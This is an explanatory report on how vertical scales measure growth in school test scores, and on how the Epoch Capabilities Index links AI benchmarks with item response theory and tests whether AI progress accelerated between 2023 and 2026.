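In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) also compared scales built from one set of reading-test answers. They found that the IRT model, the linking method and the estimator could all change the size of the gains significantly. The effect of each choice depended on the others, so a researcher can't test each one separately and add up the results.

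Decisions about content can also change the growth curve before any statistical work begins. Testers can define growth over everything taught in all grades or only over what two neighbouring grades have in common. Tong and Kolen expect these definitions to produce different growth, especially in subjects that follow the school curriculum closely. Testers can also choose shared questions from material that students should already have mastered or from material they are just starting to learn.

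### Growth in sixteen states

If the slowdown in growth came from one unusual test or method, it should disappear when results from many tests are combined. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, collected results from 16 US states for the 2007–08 school year. For each pair of neighbouring grades, they divided the difference in average scores by the combined standard deviation.

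| Grades | Reading: average gain | Reading: lowest and highest state | Mathematics: average gain | Mathematics: lowest and highest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.33, 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.27, 0.77 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.34 | −0.20, 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31, 0.72 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.28 | −0.04, 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.06, 0.84 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.32 | 0.11, 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.04, 0.58 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.29 | 0.00, 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.59 |

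A straight line fitted to each state's gains sloped downwards in 15 of the 16 states in reading and 14 in mathematics. The average slowdown was modest, and in reading it had ended by grade 5 or 6. Part of the early drop in reading came from Wyoming, where a gain of 1.29 was followed by a loss of 0.20. Without Wyoming, the first three averages are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27.

The spread of scores shrank with grade much less often than growth slowed. It tended to narrow in nine states in reading and five in mathematics, usually only slightly. Slowing growth therefore doesn't depend on a shrinking spread.

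Dadey and Briggs tried to explain the differences between states, with little success. Grade alone accounted for 19% of the variation in mathematics gains. Adding the choice of IRT model raised this to only 20%, while adding the season of testing raised it to 32%. States that tested in the fall began with larger gains and slowed more sharply. Fall scores mostly reflect what students learned the year before, so this pattern fits the idea that growth slows most in the earliest grades. But the result is less certain than it looks, because only three states tested in the fall, and one of them, Wisconsin, has exactly the same mathematics figures as West Virginia in the paper's appendix, probably by mistake.

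The small effect of the IRT model is consistent with the Colorado experiment. States that used the same model differed in their curricula, shared questions and linking methods, and these differences could easily hide the model's effect. Many states also didn't document their methods well enough for the researchers to compare them.

In two states, the average score was lower in one grade than in the grade below. The states and their contractors replaced the higher grade's average with the value expected from a smooth curve through the other grades. This may have corrected a bad link, but it means part of the growth curve was assumed.

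Errors in linking separate grade-level tests could make growth falsely appear to slow. Tests by the Northwest Evaluation Association avoid these errors because a computer selects every student's questions from a single large bank. Ballou calculated average scores for fall 2005. In reading, the gain fell from 14.7 points between grades 2 and 3 to 1.9 between grades 8 and 9, while the spread of scores stayed roughly constant. In mathematics, the gain fell from 14.0 to 2.4 points, while the spread widened by almost half. Neither linking errors nor shrinkage can therefore explain all of the slowdown on IRT scales.

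### Why a good fit cannot select the scale

Consistent results across tests still don't show that a unit means the same amount of learning in grade 2 as in grade 8. Like the Rasch model, the three-parameter model can take a different ability scale without any change in its predictions. The psychometrician Frederic Lord gave an example in 1975. To remove a correlation between questions' difficulty and discrimination, he replaced ability θ with a scale proportional to:

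ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

If θ rises from 0 to 3 in steps of 1, ω accelerates, rising by 1.42, then 2.05, then 2.84. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring θ to ω.

Yen argued in 1986 that knowledge of the subject can't identify the correct scale either. Children learn the names of letters, then their sounds, and then the meanings of groups of letters. These are different kinds of learning, and nobody has shown that they lie a certain number of units apart on one trait. Yen concluded that "choosing the right scale is not an option" and that test users should instead choose the best scale for their purpose and give their reasons.

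Even a mild transformation of test scores can remove an apparent slowdown in growth. Ballou examined the mathematics scores of 98,760 students in a southern state, where yearly gains fell almost continuously from grade 2 to grade 8. After a quadratic transformation that was close to a straight-line conversion of the original scale, the median student's yearly gains were equal to within half a point.

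The same transformation greatly changed comparisons between students. On the original scale, a student who stayed at the 90th percentile from second to third grade gained 0.95 times as much as one who stayed at the 10th. On the new scale, the stronger student gained 7.9 times as much. For growth from seventh to eighth grade, the transformation raised this ratio from 1.13 to 2.35. Few researchers would call the transformation extreme, but it changes which students appear to make the most progress, and could change which teachers do.

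### Testing for equal intervals

Ballou nevertheless rejects the conclusion that IRT scales can only rank students, because under certain conditions the answers also contain information about distances. Suppose that replacing Ann with Ben lowers the chance of a correct answer by as much as replacing an easy question with a particular harder one. If replacing Ben with Cal also matches the effect of that change of questions, then the distance from Ann to Ben equals the distance from Ben to Cal. Squaring the scale would lose this information.

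Additive conjoint measurement is the theory that states when such comparisons are consistent. One condition is that if Ann has a better chance than Ben on one question, she must have a better chance on all of them. Another, called double cancellation, concerns three students and three questions. Suppose that:

- Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1.
- Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 2.

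Ann must then do at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 1. This follows if success depends on the sum of a student's ability and a question's easiness, because Ben's ability and the easiness of question 2 cancel out when we add the two inequalities. If real students violate the rule more than chance would explain, no additive scale fits them, however we rescale the scores.

*Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales* (Briggs, 2013) proposes using these conditions to check whether a vertical scale has equal intervals, and illustrates the approach with the Lexile scale for reading comprehension. The main practical difficulty is noise, because the conditions apply to the true chances of success, while a test shows only right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improves a Bayesian method that estimates these chances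 while requiring them to obey the conditions, and applies it to simulated data and to a reading test designed to have equal intervals.

Using the wrong model may sometimes have only minor consequences. Domingue (2012), in the dissertation *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that applying the Rasch model to certain data that don't follow it compresses the lower end of the scale. The resulting distortions were small in simulations of school comparisons and educational interventions. The small distortions are less reassuring for a test of whether growth slows, because that test compares gains at different points on the scale.

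A successful test would still be weak evidence because, as Ballou points out, each student answers few questions, so real violations can easily go unnoticed. Test makers also discard questions that don't fit their model, which makes the remaining ones look more orderly than the subject is.

Even perfect data would establish equal intervals for only one property. Ballou imagines a factory where output depends on the share of time a worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. A measurement theorist would use the logarithm of the worker's share, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. An engineer timing the worker would use the share itself. A rise from 80% to 100% equals a rise from 40% to 50% on the theorist's scale but is twice as large on the engineer's. Both scales have equal intervals, so the factory's managers would have to choose between them based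 on which property they care about.

The IRT scale has a similar limitation. In the Rasch model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 logits on any question, whether it involves counting or algebra. Ballou showed 108 staff and graduate students in his university department two sets of questions, one of simple arithmetic and one that included fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. He asked who would have to learn more mathematics to go from answering two of the seven questions to mastering them all, a student with the easy set or a student with the hard set. Forty-seven chose the student with the hard set, 13 chose the other student and 33 said there was no way to tell. Only 15 gave the answer the IRT scale implies, that both would have to learn the same amount.

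## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links old and new AI benchmarks much as a vertical scale links the tests of successive school grades. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

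score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter curve of item response theory (IRT), applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together, because their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Even so, only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Including models with fewer scores gave similar results but more outliers.

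### Fitting the curves

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity that the original method minimises. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks it is:

Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + (0.1/253) × (ΣC² + ΣD² + Σα²)

The first part is ordinary least squares. The second is a regularization term, a small penalty on large values. The number of quantities to estimate is 253.

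The penalty matters most when a model's scores are at the ceiling. Suppose a model's only result is a perfect score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Least squares alone would push its estimated capability up without limit, as happens with perfect scores in IRT. With the penalty, the estimate stops at 3.3. With a penalty ten times weaker, it would stop at 4.3, and the difference is due entirely to the penalty. Epoch AI avoids this extreme case by requiring several scores per model, but a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have the same problem. The index has no maximum, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* states, but it is calculated from benchmark scores that do have one.

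The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes doesn't change any prediction either. Ho and colleagues fix both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also tried other benchmarks, and the estimates changed very little. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This multiplies every gain by the same number, so it can't create or remove an acceleration.

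### Three models and two benchmarks

An invented example shows how the linking works and where it is fragile. Suppose three models, old, middle and new, came out a year apart. On an easy benchmark with 200 questions, they score 50%, 88% and 98%, so the benchmark is saturated for the new model. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 27% and the new one 73%, but nobody ran the old model on it.

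We give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 and ignore the small penalty. The three capabilities are then the logits of the easy scores: 0, 1.99 and 3.89. The hard scores are −0.99 and 0.99 logits, so:

−0.99 = α(1.99 − D)

0.99 = α(3.89 − D)

The solution is α = 1.05 and D = 2.94. Capability rose by 1.99 in the first year and 1.90 in the second, which is nearly steady progress. But the estimate of the new model's capability depends on just four wrong answers on the easy benchmark. In the table, the number of wrong answers varies while every other score stays the same.

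| New model's wrong answers on the easy benchmark | First gain | Second gain | Slope of the hard benchmark | Difficulty of the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.99 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 0.76 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 3.30 | 0.60 | 3.64 |

Whether measured progress slows, stays steady or accelerates depends on a few questions in a saturated benchmark. The hard benchmark clearly separates the middle and new models, but its scores don't show how far apart they are, because its slope is unknown. A shallow slope and a large distance fit the two scores as well as a steep slope and a small distance.

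The remedy is another model with informative scores on both benchmarks. Suppose a fourth model gets 75% on the easy benchmark and 13% on the hard one. Comparing it with the middle model gives the hard benchmark a slope of about 1.01. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark then puts its capability at 3.95, without using its near-perfect score on the easy one. Real data contain many models like the fourth, but they help only if successive benchmarks overlap in difficulty. If one benchmark is saturated before models start scoring on the next, estimates of the difference in difficulty between them are mostly guesswork.

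### Benchmarks that are still too hard

The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. Most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The curve is flat at low scores, so overestimating difficulty adds little error to the fit. If a model scores 1% and the curve predicts 0.1%, the squared error is less than 0.0001. A ten-point miss in the middle of the range produces a squared error over a hundred times as large. Low scores therefore put a firm lower limit on a benchmark's difficulty but only a weak upper limit.

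Small changes in low scores can move the top of a fitted curve by several index points. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath with an index value of 138.8, and GPT-5 mini scored 19% with 142.0. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 0.31 and reaches 90% at an index value of about 154. If GPT-5 nano had scored 6%, the curve would reach 90% at 151, and if it had scored 10%, at 157.

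This uncertainty matters most for the latest models. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is too high, the first model to do fairly well on it gets an index value that is too high. Later scores from the middle of the range correct the mistake, because Epoch AI refits all the data together when it adds new scores. According to its FAQ, a model's index value can therefore change even if nobody has tested the model again. An apparent jump at the end of the series could shrink as more models are tested on the newest benchmarks.

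### How much one score reveals

The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower the range of models it can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

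Suppose scores on both benchmarks typically miss the curve by four percentage points. Dividing this error by the curve's slope, α·p(1−p), converts it into index points.

| Index value | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: uncertainty | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | ±2.0 | 50% | ±0.8 |
| 155 | 68% | ±2.3 | 88% | ±1.8 |
| 165 | 83% | ±3.5 | 98% | ±12 |

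ARC-AGI is the more precise of the two near its difficulty, but it is almost useless twenty points above that. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, has a similarly steep curve. In May 2026, a score of 50% on it corresponded to an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, but a score of 95% corresponded to 176 ± 4. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models, so an uncertainty of four points is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress.

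Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the reverse pattern. The study tracks the price of AI services at constant quality, and estimates the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The median standard error of these capability estimates falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth.

Part of the explanation is that Zhu's errors are based on all of a model's scores, while the FrontierMath figures are based on a single score. Epoch AI gives priority to testing leading models, which can have scores on many benchmarks, including hard ones they haven't saturated. In Zhu's statistical model, a score on a benchmark with a slope of 1 has an error of 0.449 logits. If the benchmarks' properties were known exactly, it would take about 6 such scores to reach a standard error of 0.187 and about 29 to reach 0.084.

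The two calculations also differ in their assumptions about noise. The FrontierMath figures are based on the assumption that scores miss the curve by the same number of percentage points everywhere, whereas Zhu assumes the same number of logits. In Epoch AI's current model, which falls between the two, the misses are proportional to √(p(1−p)), as sampling error is. The next table applies all three assumptions to the FrontierMath curve, with the uncertainty at 50% set to 0.75 index points.

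| Assumption about noise | At 50% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in percentage points | ±0.75 | ±4.0 | ±19 |
| Proportional to √(p(1−p)) | ±0.75 | ±1.7 | ±3.8 |
| Constant in logits | ±0.75 | ±0.75 | ±0.75 |

The first row overstates the error near the ceiling, where scores have less room to vary. The last row understates it. Zhu's 0.449 logits equal 11 percentage points at a score of 50% but only 0.4 points at 99%, which is less than the 0.7 points of sampling error alone on a 200-question benchmark. Zhu's small errors for leading models are therefore believable where they come from many unsaturated benchmarks, but not where they come from near-perfect scores.

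### Small errors on a stretched scale

A model's standard error also doesn't account for every error in the links between benchmarks. Zhu uses ten benchmarks as anchors to connect older and newer models, much as NAEP uses common questions. Nine of them could be tested for whether they behave the same way for models released at different times, and six failed. Zhu considers this pattern consistent with contamination, meaning test questions had leaked into the training data.

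Removing the six anchors hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the distances between them enough to alter the study's main result. With all ten anchors and no correction for measurement error, the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by 0.89 a year. Without the six, it fell by 0.38 a year. A test for acceleration also depends on distances, so similar rankings are little evidence that its result would stay the same.

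Ho and colleagues found weaker signs of a related problem. Their capability estimates were 0.12 units higher when based on benchmarks that major developers report than when based on benchmarks that developers don't report. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the rate they measured and was not statistically significant. However, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, while most of Zhu's anchors are older than nearly all the models in the study and have had more time to leak.

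### The Bayesian version and scores of 100%

Epoch AI announced a new way of calculating the index on 4 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It uses the same S-curve but produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value.

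Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new index values are mostly close to the old ones, differing by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The index can now also give the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

The new method starts by treating all values in a wide range as equally likely for capability and difficulty. It sets the scale's zero point by making the difficulties add up to zero, and its unit size by making the slopes multiply to one. It then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 again score 130 and 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and any uncertainty about the distance between them passes to the other models' scores. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimated distance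 between the two fixed models before conversion were 5% too small, that 44-point gap would be about two points too large. But the same error would stretch all gains by the same proportion, so it couldn't by itself produce an acceleration.

The larger change is in how the method treats misses near the ceiling. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight at every score. The new method gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ_b, and assumes that scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of:

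2σ_b√(p(1−p))

If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 points at 98%. A five-point miss is therefore 0.5 standard deviations at 50% and 1.8 at 98%. Letting the standard deviation vary with the expected score is more realistic, but it gives scores near 0% and 100% more influence.

The method describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0% and 100% but not the end points. Epoch AI therefore clips the scores before fitting, so that 100% becomes 99.9% and 0% becomes 0.1%. Tim H soon pointed out a weakness in this step in the post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (17 November 2026).

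On the logit scale, a score of 99% is ln(99), or 4.6, and 99.9% is ln(999), or 6.9. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% therefore adds 2.3 logits, more than the distance from 50% to 90%, and each further nine adds another 2.3.

The beta distribution reduces this effect, because it allows a model with a lower expected score to do unusually well on one test. The next table shows the expected score that best explains a single recorded score if σ_b is 0.1. The last two columns convert logits to index points using ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

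| Perfect score recorded as | Logits | Best-fitting expected score | Index points above the benchmark's difficulty: direct conversion | Index points above the benchmark's difficulty: beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 97.4% | 22 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 98.8% | 33 | 21 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.3% | 44 | 23 |

Even with the beta distribution, raising the clip from 99% to 99.9% adds about four index points, with no new information about the model. In the full calculation, a model's other scores reduce this effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. But strong recent models have more perfect scores on old benchmarks than weaker models, so the choice of clip probably affects the recent part of the trend most.

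The clip is also the same however many questions the test has. A model that can answer 90.5% of a certain kind of question would still get a perfect score on a test of 30 of them about one time in twenty. A perfect score on that test is therefore compatible with any value from about 2.3 logits upwards. Recording it as 99.9% replaces this lower limit with a single value. A statistical model of right and wrong answers could use the lower limit without adding an upper one, as the Tobit model does for test scores, but it would require the number of questions in each benchmark.

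The clip matters more for some purposes than for others. Zhu also moves perfect scores to 99.9%. Halving the distance to 100% adds 0.7 logits to each of these scores, but it changed the estimated annual fall in prices only from 0.50 to 0.49. That estimate averages over hundreds of models, whereas a test for acceleration at the frontier depends on a few of the strongest.

### Replacing the S-curve with a straight line

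Ho and colleagues also tried a different link function, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

score = α(C − D), limited to the range from 0 to 1

On this straight line, each percentage point between the limits represents the same gain in capability, as in a plain chart of scores. They compared it with the S-curve by repeatedly hiding a tenth of the data and predicting it from the rest. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%. The S-curve did slightly better on two other measures, which penalise the number of estimated quantities. Predictions from either curve typically missed by about ten percentage points, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

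The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line can still affect the measured acceleration. In the example with three models, the scores of 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark gave two nearly equal gains on the logistic curve, but on the straight line they give gains of 38 and 10 points. The hard benchmark doesn't correct this, because its slope becomes steeper to match the smaller second gain.

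The disagreement is smaller when benchmarks overlap well. Suppose three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the logistic scale, and the second benchmark is only one logit harder than the first. The models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the first benchmark and 27%, 50% and 73% on the second. Their average scores rise by 23 and then 19 points, which is much closer to steady progress. With dozens of overlapping benchmarks, a model near the ceiling of one is in the middle of another, and both curves should show broadly similar long-run trends.

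But this reasoning holds only if all the benchmarks share the same kind of curve. If newer benchmarks flatten earlier or later than older ones, equal steps on the index don't correspond to equal steps on a common curve. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it regards the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Because the two link functions fit almost equally well, this claim needs evidence beyond the fit.

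### One ability or several

The index gives each model a single number, although models differ in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues checked how well that number predicts scores on individual benchmarks. On average, the number explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham, who analyzed essentially the same data and found two main dimensions. The first resembles the index, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

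In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the question using scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs all its models under one procedure. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Some configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with a same-sized table of random numbers. Only the first factor was stronger than chance would produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

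A dominant first factor doesn't prove there is only one ability. If coding and science were separate skills but both improved every year, newer models would still be better at both, and the scores would be strongly correlated. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. After removing the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out no change.

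In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation on the four work-related ones, and three factors explained 80.8%. This improvement is small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, but they predicted the work-related scores less accurately. A single number therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences between these models.

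Even a small second dimension can distort a trend if the mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose that knowledge improves steadily by one unit a year and coding by two. An index that gives coding a quarter of the weight rises by 1.25 units a year. If newer benchmarks raise coding's weight to three quarters, the index rises by 1.75 units a year, which is 40% faster, even though neither skill has accelerated. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and found that this barely changed the average rate of progress. But random removal leaves the gradual shift from older kinds of benchmark to newer ones largely in place.

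Separate indexes for each skill could reveal such a shift, and Epoch AI publishes versions for mathematics and software engineering. These indexes keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. This method forces the indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so Epoch AI warns against using them to compare long-run progress between fields. They can still show a one-off jump in one field.

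### Applying a theory of exams to AI models

One difference between the capability index's data and exam results is that the index uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. With this method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

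A benchmark's curve may also not be logistic, even if each question's curve is. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1. As capability rises from −1.5 to 1.5, the score climbs only from 41% to 59%, because the model already gets most of the easy half right and still gets most of the hard half wrong. A second rise of the same size, to 4.5, takes the score to 91%. If we estimated capability from these scores using a single logistic curve, the second rise would look much larger than the first.

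Testing conditions vary too. The scores in Zhu's price study come from Epoch AI's own runs (23%), other testers' leaderboards (34%), developers (26%) and unidentified sources (17%). They may involve different prompts, tools and amounts of computation, and NAEP's 1986 reading results went wrong after much smaller differences in procedure. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchors but only 19% of those on the other benchmarks, so if they tend to report flattering results, the bias would be greatest in the scores that link old and new models.

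The gaps in the table aren't random either. Developers choose which results to publish, and testers often have little reason to run a new model on an old benchmark or an old model on a new one. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. It could also strengthen the scale by running older models on new benchmarks, because scores from the same model on old and new benchmarks determine how far apart those benchmarks are on the scale.

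## Epoch AI's tests for a speed-up between 2023 and 2026

Once many benchmarks share one scale, we can test for acceleration by taking the best index value at each date and checking whether a straight line fits the series. Epoch AI has run such tests on simulated data, on index values back to 2021, and on four measures of capability at once. The results suggest faster progress from 2024 on, but they are much weaker evidence about what kind of speed-up it was.

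### Finding an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues first checked whether their method could detect an acceleration that they had built into simulated data. In the simulations, the capability of AI models grows in a straight line until, for example, the start of 2027, and then grows twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model got scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores between about 5% and 95%. They then estimated capability from these scores alone.

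To look for the acceleration, they fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier models, with the date where the lines meet determined by the fit. They counted a detection when the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a set threshold. With a realistic amount of noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

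The method also produced many false positives. In simulations without acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. One likely reason is that a few months after a break, the later slope depends on very few frontier models. Suppose two models come out 0.2 years apart, and each capability value is typically off by 0.05 units. The slope between them then has an error of about 0.35 units a year, compared with a normal rate of progress of 0.55 units a year.

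An alarm is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. With a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm would raise a 20% prior probability of acceleration to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further. On the real scores, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The slope increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2.

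Real data are also harder to analyse than the simulated data. The simulation generated scores with the same S-curve that was used to analyse them, and dropping scores near 0% and 100% removed most of the ceiling effect. The simulations test how well the method works on noisy data, but not whether the index has the right scale.

### The April 2024 breakpoint

In December 2025, Epoch AI applied a similar method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them count as frontier models, because they set a new record on the index when they came out. The analysis fitted a piecewise regression to these 17:

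index value = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before τ and b + c after it. For any given τ, this is an ordinary regression. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, which was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

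The size of the speed-up depends heavily on a few old models. Only six frontier models came out before the breakpoint, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. From Gopher, the first in the series, to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by 10.1 points a year. If the series starts three months later, with GPT-3.5, the rise was only 4.1 points a year. The later slope of 15.5 points a year is 1.5 times the first figure and 3.8 times the second. Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, although it found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

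### The cost of searching for a breakpoint

Two connected lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which both penalise each extra estimated quantity. Lower values are better, and the two-line model scored lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC.

These criteria treat the breakpoint as one more quantity, like a slope. But the computer searches through the whole period for the date at which random scatter looks most like a bend, which makes ordinary significance tests too generous. Suppose that progress is perfectly steady and releases are evenly spaced. A test for a bend at a date chosen in advance will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If we instead test the best date in the middle 80% of the period, the false positive rate rises to roughly 20%. (It doesn't rise to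 nearly 100%, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit and so aren't independent chances.)

For the 2024 result, the published AIC values imply a p-value of about 0.7% if the date of the bend was fixed in advance. We estimate that allowing for the search over dates raises it to about 4%, which is still evidence of a bend, but several times weaker than it first looks.

Resampling the data doesn't remove this problem, because each sample comes from the same 17 models and inherits any chance pattern in them. Two lines beat one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models.

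Two lines would also fit the data better than one if progress had curved upwards smoothly, and the best breakpoint would then tend to fall near the middle of the series. The middle is late November 2023, only about four months before the breakpoint Epoch AI found. The December analysis did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single break they tested.

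### Eight curves judged by their predictions

Epoch AI's April 2026 study fitted eight kinds of trend, including smooth curves, to each of its measures (y) over time in years (t).

| Trend | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | can differ between the two groups |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two connected lines | changes once at most |
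| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers compared the curves by their errors on data that hadn't been used to fit them. They used expanding-window validation, in which they fit each curve to the data up to a certain date and predicted everything after it, then added the next observation, refit the curve and repeated the process. For the capabilities index, the first window ended in June 2024.

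The main measure of accuracy was the root mean square error over the following six months. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count disproportionately. If a curve misses three releases by 1, 2 and 3 points, its error is about 2.2 points. The researchers chose the six-month period in advance, as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having only a few years of data. They also calculated the error for the next release alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months.

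This validation protects against curves that just follow noise, but it differs from forecasting because the researchers already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had become important. Someone choosing curves in early 2024 would probably not have included a reasoning split. The windows also overlap, so they mostly test the curves on the same change of pace repeatedly.

### How more frequent releases can look like faster progress

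If companies release models more often, progress can appear to speed up even when the technology improves at a constant rate. Suppose the technology improves by one point a month, and companies release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. Each model reflects the state of the technology on its release date. The table shows the average level in each half-year, calculated in two ways.

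| Half-year | Best model available: average | Best model available: gain | Interpolated: average | Interpolated: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 3 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 6 | 21 | 6 |

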